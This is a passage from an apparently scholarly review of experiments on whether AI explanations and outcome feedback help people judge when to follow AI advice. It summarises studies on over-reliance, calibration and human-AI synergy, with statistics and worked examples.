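Fok and Weld consider this use of a track record. They note that experienced photographers override automatic exposure in snow because they know it often fails there. But they argue that also considering the explanation rarely helps unless it allows verification. The example with two cues shows that, in principle, an explanation can help without allowing verification. This may matter for the re-analysis, where only four studies had both explanations and feedback. Fok and Weld judge that the explanations in two of them, one led by Alufaisan and the other by Bansal, did not allow verification. If those explanations helped people, they probably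 did so through the track record.

### When feedback teaches

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes "kind" from "wicked" learning environments. In a kind environment, people get prompt and accurate feedback under conditions like those they will face later. In a wicked one, the feedback is missing, late or misleading. One of Hogarth's examples is a doctor who became famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor was infecting patients by examining their tongues by hand without washing in between, but each new case seemed to confirm the doctor's skill.

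People can learn fairly easily when an AI is wrong in an experiment that shows the correct answer after every trial, but this is harder in bank lending. If loan officers reject everyone the AI expects to default, they never find out which of those people would have repaid, so they can't identify the AI's false alarms.

People can be slow to learn even from accurate feedback when outcomes depend partly on chance. In 2008, Natalia Karelaia and Hogarth published a meta-analysis of 249 tasks in which people judged something from several cues. In the studies of learning, the most effective feedback was information about the task, such as how strongly each cue predicts the outcome. In the example above, people told that the AI is right 95% of the time with A and 65% with B could use the best strategy from the first trial.

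### What an ideal decision-maker would gain

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reply directly to Fok and Weld and reject the claim that useful explanations must allow verification. They start from an ideal decision-maker who sees the features of the case and the AI's answer, and knows how these relate to the truth. An explanation computed from the features and the answer cannot add anything:

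*R*(features, answer, explanation) = *R*(features, answer),

where *R* is the best expected score with the given information. Explanations can therefore help only people who fail to use everything in front of them. Verification is one way to help such people, but an explanation might also draw their attention to something they had overlooked. Even a general statement of the AI's accuracy can be useful, if it leads people to make better use of what they know.

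Much of this is compatible with Fok and Weld's argument. A highlighted path through a maze helps ordinary people a lot, even though an ideal decision-maker would see the way at once and gain nothing from it. The disagreement is about whether explanations can also help ordinary people in other ways, and the example with two cues suggests that they can. But the ideal decision-maker in the proof already knows how often the AI is right with each cue, whereas real people have to learn this from feedback or be told.

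The same researchers also re-analysed two earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with showing the answer alone, and highlighting random words raised it by 7 points. The AI was much better at the task than the participants, so anything that made them follow it more often would have raised their accuracy. The improvement is therefore not strong evidence against Fok and Weld, even though highlighted words cannot verify that a review is fake.

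### Wrong beliefs and poor choices

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people who have AI advice with an ideal decision-maker to work out why they fall short. A person may have wrong beliefs about how often the AI is right, or may have correct beliefs and use them badly. Telling people the AI's accuracy might solve the first problem but not the second.

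The usual definition of over-reliance does not separate the two, and it also counts bad luck as a mistake. Fok and Weld give the example of two identical loan applications that receive the same advice, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under this definition, following the advice was right in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

The framework looks at how often people follow the AI when they disagree with it. It compares a person's actual score, *B*, with three others:

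- *R*₀ is the score from always following the AI or never following it, whichever is better.
- *R* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best choice in each case.
- *R*ₘ is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI as often as the person does, but can choose the best cases in which to do so.

The shortfall then has two parts:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

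discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀).

In the example with two cues, *R*₀ is 80% and *R* is 85%. Someone who always follows the AI has a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss, because they don't choose which cases to follow it in. Someone who follows it only on B scores 70%. If the questions are yes-or-no and this person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, their reliance loss is about 0.35 and their discrimination loss is about 2.65. They would gain a little by following the AI less often and much more by following it in different cases.

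These losses measure behaviour, so they do not directly show what people believe. Someone with a large discrimination loss could trust the wrong cue, or could know the right one but not pay attention to it. Researchers could distinguish these two possibilities by asking participants how likely the AI is to be right in each case.

Guo, Wu and colleagues applied the framework to law school admission questions from Bansal and colleagues' study. Participants followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Nearly all of the performance loss came from following the AI in the wrong cases, and explanations did not noticeably reduce that loss. The main analysis probably overstates what an ideal decision-maker could achieve, because it treats every case as unique, leaving no uncertainty about the answer. A more cautious version led to the same conclusions. In Lai and Tan's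 hotel review study, even an ideal decision-maker would have done only slightly better than the AI alone, so no explanation could have produced much synergy.

### Experiments that give people too little to go on

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if an ideal decision-maker could have found a better one with the same information. They imagine an experiment in which people use an AI's predictions to decide whether to book flights that might be delayed. Participants know that the AI is right 80% of the time and see a confidence score for each prediction. They do not know how common delays are, and they get no feedback.

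The confidence score in this example does not take into account whether the AI predicted a delay, so even an ideal decision-maker could not work out how likely a particular flight was to be late. Without that probability, there is no best decision to compare people's choices with. If participants who see explanations follow more wrong advice, the researchers therefore could not conclude from this that explanations cause over-reliance.

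Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies from the survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*. Their standard applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven gave participants enough information in every condition, and three more did so in some conditions. Another 25 did not, and four reported too little detail to tell.

An experiment that does not meet this standard can still show that an explanation raised or lowered accuracy, if it assigned explanations at random, but it cannot show that people reasoned badly. Participants who have no way of knowing whether to trust cue A or cue B are not irrational to pick B. The maze experiments meet the standard even without feedback, because the maze contains the answer.

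Feedback can supply some of the missing information, but Hullman and colleagues note that people learn little from any one trial and may need many. Feedback also makes the best decision change during the experiment, because participants know more on the last trial than on the first. Researchers can instead state the relevant probabilities or show solved examples before the task begins. Some experiments without feedback may therefore give participants a better idea of when to trust the AI than those that show 20 outcomes.

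## Experiments in which people never learn the right answer

Most studies of AI advice give no outcome feedback. Some withhold it on purpose so that outcomes do not change how participants see the AI. An explanation can then help only through what participants can work out from it, the case, and what they already know.

Seven recent papers describe experiments in which people never learn the right answer. In most of them, explanations either led people to follow the AI more often or made no detectable difference. Some kinds of explanation made people worse at resisting wrong advice, but one experiment found a large benefit. None of the seven papers compares people with and without feedback, so they cannot show whether feedback would have changed the results.

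### More reliance without better judgement

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested written explanations of an AI's verdicts on used-car prices. The 240 participants, all with some experience of buying or assessing used cars, judged whether the asking price in each of 16 advertisements was reasonable or too high. A language model gave them its verdict on each price, using the photographs and specifications. It was right 75% of the time, according to three car experts, but participants never learned the experts' answers. Half the participants saw a short explanation with each verdict.

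With explanations, participants followed right advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%. They overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% without explanations, which is a small enough difference to be chance. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. However, if explanations had made people follow wrong advice 4.7 points more often as well, accuracy would still have risen by

0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 4.7 ≈ 2.4 points.

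Most of the improvement could therefore have come simply from people following the AI's advice more often. The researchers also tested whether explanations changed people's responses to right and wrong advice differently, and found no sign that they did. Explanations increased reliance, but there was no clear increase in over-reliance and no evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

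Even the most accurate group made the right decision 66.9% of the time, so it would have done better by always following the AI. Across all groups, participants overruled right advice in 20.8% of decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%.

Some participants also saw two partial verdicts, one based on the photographs alone and one on the specifications alone. These are explanations in a broad sense, because they show what the overall verdict was based on. Participants who saw them followed right advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) and overruled wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). Both differences were statistically significant, so here the extra information did increase over-reliance.

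### Examples that support wrong answers

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, found over-reliance with a different type of explanation. They asked 274 people to identify the birds in 12 photographs, using a reference picture of each species. Participants answered before and after seeing the AI's answer, which was right for 7 of the 12 photographs. They did not learn their own accuracy until the end.

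One group saw highlights on the parts of the photograph that most influenced the AI's answer. Another saw the two most similar photographs from the AI's training data. A third saw the similar photographs with highlights, and a fourth saw no explanation.

| Explanation | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
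| Highlights | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar photographs | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Similar photographs with highlights | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

The two groups shown similar photographs, combined, were less likely to keep a correct answer than the group without explanations (95% confidence interval for the difference: 1.0 to 24.6 percentage points). They were also more likely to switch to correct advice than the group shown only highlights. These effects roughly cancelled out, and no type of explanation led to higher final accuracy than the AI's answer by itself. The researchers did not plan these comparisons in advance, so the results need to be replicated.

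A likely reason is that the photographs supported wrong answers as well as right ones. When the AI misidentified a bird, both photographs usually showed the species it had wrongly named. In a second task, participants tried to guess the AI's answer from its explanation. When the AI was wrong and the explanation matched its answer well, people shown similar photographs guessed its answer correctly about 34 percentage points more often than people shown highlights. The photographs helped people identify the AI's answer but did not help them reject its mistakes.

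### Explanations with no detectable effect

An experiment can also separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice by showing one after the other. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, did this with 27 master's students, who solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the puzzle that had most influenced the AI. They could change their answer at each stage. The paper describes no feedback, though it does not explicitly rule it out.

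The explanation made students more confident in their answers but no more accurate. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the AI's answer and 3.81 after the explanation.

The researchers also analyzed right and wrong advice separately, using puzzles on which the student and the AI initially disagreed. When the AI was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy went from 64.8% to 62.0%, a change that could easily be due to chance. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Students also saw the explanation only after deciding whether to accept the AI's answer.

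A second experiment, with 100 students, avoided this problem. Twenty of them worked without AI, and the other 80 saw the advice and any explanation together. Students who saw a written explanation corrected 16% of the AI's mistakes, while those who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 38%. The differences between groups were not quite statistically significant. The two groups also got advice from different AI models, on sets of puzzles that the researchers chose separately, so the gap may not be due to the explanations.

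Time pressure or complicated explanations could have caused results like these. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) tested both possibilities in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, using three experiments with a total of 791 students. Participants decided whether 16 job applicants met a list of criteria, and those with AI advice received correct advice 75% of the time. Everyone got detailed feedback on two practice CVs, but the researchers don't describe any feedback on the 16 that followed.

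In the first experiment, colours marked the words that most affected the AI's verdict, and participants had 60 seconds for each CV. The second removed the time limit. The third replaced the colours with a bar chart showing how fully the applicant met each criterion. The researchers expected the chart to expose some of the AI's mistakes, since an applicant with a full bar for every criterion should not get the verdict "unsuitable".

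None of these changes helped. When the advice was wrong, participants made the wrong decision on 37% to 39% of CVs, while people with no advice were wrong on 27% to 29% of all CVs. This suggests that participants relied too much on the AI, but explanations did not significantly increase or reduce this over-reliance in any of the three experiments. The bar charts made participants more confident in their decisions when the advice was wrong. Checking the bars meant reading much of the CV, so the charts may have saved little effort.

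### Answering first, and reading the evidence

An experiment's procedure can affect reliance on the AI more than the explanations do. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. About half saw the AI's prediction from the start (a one-step workflow), and the others gave their own answer before seeing it (a two-step workflow). Within each group, about half also saw the three facts that best fitted the AI's prediction. Participants learned only at the end how many they had got right.

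Explanations had no significant effect on how often people followed the AI, either overall or when it was wrong. But answering first increased over-reliance, with the odds of accepting wrong advice about 1.6 times as high in the two-step workflow. In an earlier experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had found that answering first reduces over-reliance, probably because it makes people think for themselves. The new result does not overturn that finding, because everyone saw the same 15 students, the AI was wrong about only four of them, and something unusual about those four could have produced the difference.

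The explanations in this experiment were also unlikely to expose mistakes. The researchers simulated the AI and used a simple rule to pick the facts that best supported each prediction. A wrong prediction therefore came with three facts that supported it, much as the AI's wrong answers in the bird experiment usually came with two photographs of the wrong species.

Explanations had no significant effect on reliance in either workflow, but people who saw them reported more trust in the two-step workflow, where they answered first, than in the one-step workflow. People without explanations reported about the same trust in both. The correlation between trust and how often people followed the AI was only 0.25. Researchers who measured only trust could therefore have concluded that explanations matter when people answer first.

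People can sometimes tell right advice from wrong without feedback if they can see the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. For each claim, participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research, and they could open the two documents the AI had relied on. The researchers don't mention giving any feedback on these choices. Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

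| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The small differences between the groups were not statistically significant. However, explanations made people less likely to open every document. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened them all, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Some people apparently used the explanation as a summary and read less of the evidence. This did not noticeably harm their decisions, but it might if the summaries were less faithful to the documents.

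The documents probably helped people spot wrong verdicts, but the experiment cannot show by how much, because every participant had access to them. Everyone also saw how certain the AI was. Choosing more research is a weaker response than overruling the AI, because people can do it without knowing the right answer.

### Effects that may cancel out

An average effect near zero could also hide two opposing effects. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked for such effects in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. In their experiment, 200 people judged whether 12 cars were worth more or less than $15,000. About half saw which features had influenced the AI's answer. Nobody received information about their performance at any point.

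The main outcome was how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice. Participants who saw explanations found the AI more transparent, and those who found it more transparent made this mistake less often, other things being equal. But participants who saw explanations also thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with making the mistake more often. The researchers found no comparable pattern for switches from a wrong answer to right advice.

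This could explain why similar explanations seem to help in one experiment and harm in another. If an explanation prompts both scrutiny and trust, which effect is stronger may depend on the task and the people. But the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the 12 tasks, so they cannot rule out that following the AI more often led people to see it as competent.

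### An experiment in which explanations helped

The clearest benefit appeared in the last of the three experiments by Cohen and colleagues. Eighty students answered ten logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test, with advice from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. As with the puzzles, they don't mention giving any feedback.

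| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the AI's explanations followed more of its right advice and corrected more of its wrong advice than students who did not. Greater compliance alone could not have produced their 72.5% score, because following all of the advice would have given them 60%. They had to correct some of the AI's mistakes, unless they could already score that high on their own. The 48.5% score of the group with no explanations makes that unlikely. The experiment had no group without AI, so it cannot strictly establish synergy.

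The evidence is stronger for accuracy than for error correction. The paper gives the same test statistic for both, which suggests a copying mistake, and reports pairwise group comparisons only for accuracy. Each group had 20 students, who each saw four wrong answers, so the error-correction rates being compared are 38 out of 80 and 22 out of 80. The gap is substantial but comes from only four questions.

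Explanations may have helped here because a logic question contains everything needed to work out the answer, so a reader can check an argument against the text. The researchers also asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about each of the four options and its confidence in each. If students could compare the case for every option, they had more information for judging the AI's answer than the participants who saw only facts or photographs supporting the AI's choice.

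Neither reason fully accounts for the result. Vasconcelos and colleagues had argued that checking an explanation of a logic question can take as much effort as answering it, in which case explanations should help little. The human experts' explanations covered the same questions as the AI's but helped much less. The wording or detail of the AI's explanations may have made the difference. If so, the result might not hold for another model or set of questions.

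### What people use instead of feedback

People who are never told the right answers still form opinions about an AI, and they can base them partly on how plausible its advice seems. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, studied how people weigh advice and how advisers gain and lose a reputation. Someone who knows roughly when an event took place can discount a date that is centuries off without learning the exact year. This check is only as good as the person's own knowledge, and someone who is badly mistaken will find good advice implausible.

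People can also compare the AI's answers with their own. In the first puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident and 36% when they were most confident. Over many cases, such comparisons can also shape a person's general opinion of an adviser. If an adviser keeps agreeing with answers the person feels sure of, it seems reliable.

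Without feedback, people can judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them when they are confident, which Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) call "agreement in confidence" in *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation*. In their experiments with simulated advisers on a visual task, people could learn which advisers were more accurate without any feedback, as long as the advisers' judgements were independent of their own. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback Is Limited*, found a similar effect with AI advice in three randomised experiments. When participants knew nothing about a model's performance, they relied on it more if it had agreed with them on cases where they were confident. This effect changed once participants learned how well the model had performed overall, as one would expect if they had been using agreement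 to estimate its performance.

There is a good reason to give more weight to confident answers. Suppose a person is right with probability *c* on a yes-or-no question, the AI is right with probability *r*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

probability of agreement = *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *r*).

If the person is right 95% of the time, they will agree with an 80% accurate AI on 77% of questions and with a 60% accurate AI on 59%, a difference that is fairly easy to notice. If the person is right only 60% of the time, the figures are 56% and 52%, and telling the two AIs apart would take a great many questions. Confidence helps people judge the AI only if it goes with accuracy, because people who are sure of a wrong answer will rate the AI lower for being right.

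### When agreement misleads

The calculation above also assumes that the person and the AI make unrelated mistakes. Suppose a person confidently answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. One AI makes different mistakes from the person, and another shares most of the person's misconceptions.

| | AI with different mistakes | AI with shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the person is right (80 questions) | 74 | 78 |
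| Right when the person is wrong (20 questions) | 16 | 2 |
| Total right | 90 | 80 |
| Agrees with the person | 78 | 96 |

The second AI agrees with the person on 96 questions (78 that both get right and 18 that both get wrong), while the first agrees on only 78. Someone who judges by agreement will prefer the second AI, but following it would leave them with 80 right answers, as before, while following the first would give them 90. The first AI corrects 16 of the person's 20 mistakes, but without feedback each correction looks to the person like an error by the AI.

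In a study by Spillner and colleagues, participants who felt they knew enough about university studies reported more trust in the AI when they had answered first. The researchers suggest that the AI's predictions and explanations may have confirmed these participants' own reasoning, but they did not test this. If they are right, an explanation could raise trust by giving the reasons a person already had in mind, even when those reasons are bad.

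People can make the same mistake when the agreement is inside an AI system. In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the researchers selected advertisements so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two partial verdicts agreed. When the partial verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the share of wrong advice they overruled from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the partial verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and could easily share its errors.

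Agreement can also mislead people when the questions they are confident about differ from the ones they need help with. Suppose a person is right on 95% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones, while the AI is right on 98% of the easy questions and 55% of the hard ones. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 93% of the easy questions, and the person may reasonably conclude that the AI is excellent. If they then follow it on the hard questions, their accuracy falls from 65% to 55%. They would learn little from agreement on the hard questions, because they often get those wrong themselves, so they would need to see some of the correct answers to find out how reliable the AI is on them.

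## Experiments in which everyone gets feedback and the explanations differ

If feedback makes explanations useful, then in experiments where everyone gets feedback, people who see explanations should do better than people who see only the AI's advice. These experiments hold the task, the AI and the feedback constant, which was not possible in the pooled estimate from the 74 studies.

Berger and colleagues based that estimate on four studies published between 2020 and 2023. The AI systems in them are now very old. One was a neural network with two layers of 50 units each, tiny even for its time. But the studies still show how people used explanations when they could see how their decisions turned out.

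### Reoffending and income

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues ran the simplest test, with 300 people recruited online. Half predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, and half predicted whether people had a high or low income. For each task, 50 people worked without AI, 50 saw the AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation was a short rule listing the facts that were enough to determine the AI's prediction, whatever the other facts were.

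Everyone did 10 practice cases and then 50 more. After each decision, they saw whether they had been right. Because there were only two possible answers, they could also work out whether the AI had been right.

The AI predicted reoffending correctly 69% of the time, compared with 64% for people working alone, and predicted income correctly 84% of the time. People predicting income were more accurate with the AI's help than without it, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not make them significantly more accurate (p = 0.28). For reoffending, neither the predictions nor the explanations made a significant difference.

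People followed the AI's correct predictions more often than its wrong ones, so they had some sense of when it was mistaken. Explanations did not significantly improve this discrimination.

Only one of the 100 people who saw the AI's income predictions outperformed it. Of those who saw its reoffending predictions, 10 of the 50 without explanations outperformed it, compared with 3 of the 50 with explanations. If explanations had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence that explanations did harm and no evidence that they helped.

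The experiment could easily have missed a true gain of 2 or 3 percentage points. Individual scores had a standard deviation of roughly 10 points, so the difference between two groups of 50 had a margin of error of about 4 points.

People may have paid little attention to the explanations, since they took about as long to decide with explanations as without. When asked about their strategy, 80 of the 200 people with AI help described using the facts of the case and did not mention the AI. Only 16 said they had mainly followed it. Feedback does not seem to have corrected this, even though nearly everyone in the income task would have done at least as well by following the AI every time, and they saw 50 outcomes that could have shown them this.

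Alufaisan and colleagues also compared five earlier experiments, and the results were the opposite of what one would expect if feedback made explanations useful. Explanations improved accuracy in two experiments where participants were not told whether their decisions were correct, one on the fat content of food and one on fake hotel reviews. Explanations did not help in two others that did give this feedback, one on the risks of reoffending and loan default and one on income.

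Five experiments are too few to show that feedback makes explanations less useful, and their tasks differed. The two experiments in which explanations helped used photographs and text, while the others used tables of facts about defendants, borrowers or houses. Alufaisan and colleagues suggest that explanations may help only when the material is highly intuitive. This would also fit their own results, since both of their tasks used tables.

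### Reviews and law school questions

Gagan Bansal and colleagues designed their 2021 study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, so that people and AI together could outperform either alone. They had noticed that explanations improved people's performance in earlier studies only when the AI alone was better than both the people and the combination. In that situation, people can improve just by following the AI more often. They therefore used AI systems about as accurate as their participants, who judged whether beer reviews and Amazon reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test.

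People with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues' re-analysis of the law school questions is consistent with these findings.

In their supplement, Berger and colleagues attribute more effects to this study than to all the other studies with feedback and explanations combined. The list has errors, but if the study has close to that much weight, a good part of the positive pooled estimate comes from tasks in which people did equally well without explanations.

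Synergy is easier to achieve when the person and the AI are about equally good. Suppose they answer yes-or-no questions and make unrelated mistakes. The person is right with probability *c* and the AI with probability *r*, where *r* is at least as high as *c*. When they agree, there is nothing to decide. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the person has to work out which. To match the AI's accuracy, the person must choose correctly in this share of the disagreements:

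*r*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*r*(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *r*)].

| Person alone | AI alone | How often they disagree | Disagreements the person must settle correctly to match the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 32% | 50% |
| 75% | 85% | 33% | 65% |
| 70% | 90% | 34% | 79% |

In the first row, anyone who settles disagreements with the AI slightly better than chance will outperform both the AI and what they would do alone. They may be able to do this just by knowing which of their own answers are guesses. In the last row, a person who settles three-quarters of the disagreements correctly still does worse than the AI. Explanations of the same quality could therefore accompany positive synergy in one study and negative synergy in another.

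However, people and an AI with similar accuracy do not always make better decisions together. In the reoffending task, the AI was only about 5 points more accurate than people working alone, but its predictions did not significantly improve their decisions. People and the AI saw the same few facts about each defendant and may have made many of the same mistakes, which would have left few for either to correct.

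### Leaves, and an uncertain fourth study

The most favourable result comes from a small 2020 study by Fumeng Yang and colleagues. In it, 33 people identified leaves with the help of an image classifier, which showed them example leaves to explain its answers. People who had the classifier and the examples made much better decisions than either people or the classifier alone.

Of the four studies, the leaf study best fits the idea that feedback makes explanations useful. Similar pictures came with a clear gain there, whereas in the bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues, where participants got no feedback, similar photographs made people worse at resisting wrong answers. But the two experiments differed in much more than feedback. People can also use labelled examples to do the task itself, by comparing the leaf with the pictures and naming it without relying on the classifier's answer.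 The leaf study also mainly compared ways of displaying the examples, and had few participants for each.

The fourth study is probably *Interaction of Thoughts* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), an experiment on labelling images. Berger and colleagues cite a different paper from the same conference, *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), which used logic questions, but their supplement describes the task as labelling images. The reference list in the preprint by Vaccaro and colleagues also includes the image paper and not the one on logic questions. Berger and colleagues' supplement lists a fifth study with explanations, on liver images, which would bring the number of studies with feedback to 11 instead of the 10 in their article.

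In *Interaction of Thoughts*, people and an AI negotiated which kinds of image each should label, based on how well each could do it. This made the team faster and more accurate. But dividing up the images is a different task from deciding whether to follow advice on one, so if this paper is the fourth study, any synergy in it is weak evidence that explanations help people judge advice.

### A tutorial with four correct answers

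He, Kuiper and Gadiraju gave 249 people logic questions, each based on a short passage and with four possible answers. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and could then change theirs. About half of them saw the AI's answer with highlights on the five pieces of text that a language model had identified as most important.

Everyone answered six questions, then four more, then another six. Only about half the participants in each group got feedback, and only on the middle four questions, which they received as a tutorial. It showed them the correct answers and, when they had chosen wrongly, a handwritten explanation of why their choice was wrong. The others answered the same four questions without feedback.

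Overall, participants were right 57% of the time and the AI was right 67% of the time. Neither the tutorial nor the highlights significantly affected accuracy on the last six questions. The researchers also found no sign that the highlights helped more after the tutorial than without it (p = 0.82), as they should have if feedback had made the highlights more useful.

This experiment tests the idea directly but imprecisely. It had about 62 people in each group and only six questions to score, so it could reliably detect a change in the effect of the highlights only if the tutorial changed that effect by about 10 percentage points or more.

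The tutorial also understated the AI's accuracy. The researchers made the AI right on two of the four tutorial questions, but on four of every six questions in the rest of the experiment. Someone who took the tutorial as a fair sample would have concluded that the AI was right only half the time. Even accurate feedback can mislead people in this way when they see few outcomes.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju also report that the tutorial's effect depended on how people had rated themselves. Among people who had overestimated their score on the first six questions, accuracy rose from 46% to 51% after the tutorial, but the rise was not statistically significant. Among those who had underestimated their score, accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. The researchers suggest that these people may have become overconfident or lost faith in the AI after seeing its mistakes.

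Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation for at least part of this. People who get lucky on six questions are more likely to have underestimated their score, and people who get unlucky are more likely to have overestimated it. Even without a tutorial, both groups would tend to move back towards the average of 57% on the next six questions, which is roughly what happened. Measuring the tutorial's effect would require comparing these changes with those among similar people who did not get the tutorial.

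### Could feedback still matter?

The experiments by Bansal and by Alufaisan provide the best comparisons. When everyone had feedback, explanations did not improve on the AI's advice alone in either one. Feedback therefore probably does not reliably make explanations of this kind helpful. The positive synergy in the re-analysis probably comes more from tasks where people and the AI were evenly matched.

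Feedback could still matter by protecting people from misleading explanations. Suppose explanations lower accuracy by 3 points when people get no feedback and make no difference when they do. An experiment that gave everyone feedback would find only that explanations had no effect. To detect the protection, researchers also have to test people without feedback, as experiments that assign feedback at random do. There may be little harm to prevent, however, because explanations had no clear effect on accuracy in most of the experiments without feedback.

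More generally, explanations tend to add little to AI advice. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis that does not focus on feedback, found that people did better with explained advice than with no support, but only slightly better than with AI support without explanations. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even the small average benefit may be overestimated.

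The quality of the explanations may matter more than feedback. Cohen and colleagues found a large benefit from ChatGPT-5's written explanations on law school admission questions, in an experiment that does not appear to have included feedback. Several years earlier, Bansal and colleagues used the same kind of question with feedback and a much weaker AI, and found no benefit from the explanations. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify what produced the better result, but it was clearly not feedback.

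### How accurate an explanation has to be

An explanation can also fail because it misdescribes what the AI did. Feedback may not make up for this, since people would be trying to learn from misleading information. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate people need explanations to be, using a task where participants could not rely on prior knowledge.

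The 200 participants saw jagged curves and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each one "Class A" or "Class B". The researchers had added a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B somewhere in each curve. The rest of the curve contained random peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to find by eye. A heatmap showed participants where to look.

Participants had to learn from feedback that a peak meant A and a valley meant B, because the heatmap did not show this. They did 20 training trials in which they saw the AI's actual label after each prediction, then 20 test trials without feedback. For one group, the heatmap covered exactly the right part of the curve. For the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that part.

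| Overlap with the right part of the curve | Average accuracy on the test trials | People who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

During training, only the group with fully correct heatmaps was reliably above the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, and it reached that point by the seventh trial. On the test trials, the group with 85% overlap was also clearly above chance, and the group with 70% overlap was slightly above it. Accuracy was clearly lower with 70% and 55% overlap than with 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the 95% confidence interval ran from about 15 points lower to about 2 points higher for the 85% group.

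Less accurate heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who learned the task. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of the test trials right. The other 28 did not master the simple rule in 20 trials, and many of them stayed near chance. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%, so heatmaps that were mostly right helped most people very little, even with feedback after every training trial.

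These results concern predicting what an AI will do, which is different from judging whether it is right. A person might know that a lending model rejects everyone under 25, and so predict its decisions for them perfectly, without knowing which of those applicants would have repaid. In this experiment the two were the same, because the simulated AI was always right. Participants also never saw its answer before giving their own, so they had no advice to accept or reject. Baer and colleagues propose varying the accuracy of the AI and of the explanation separately, which would show whether people notice when an explanation accurately describes bad reasoning.

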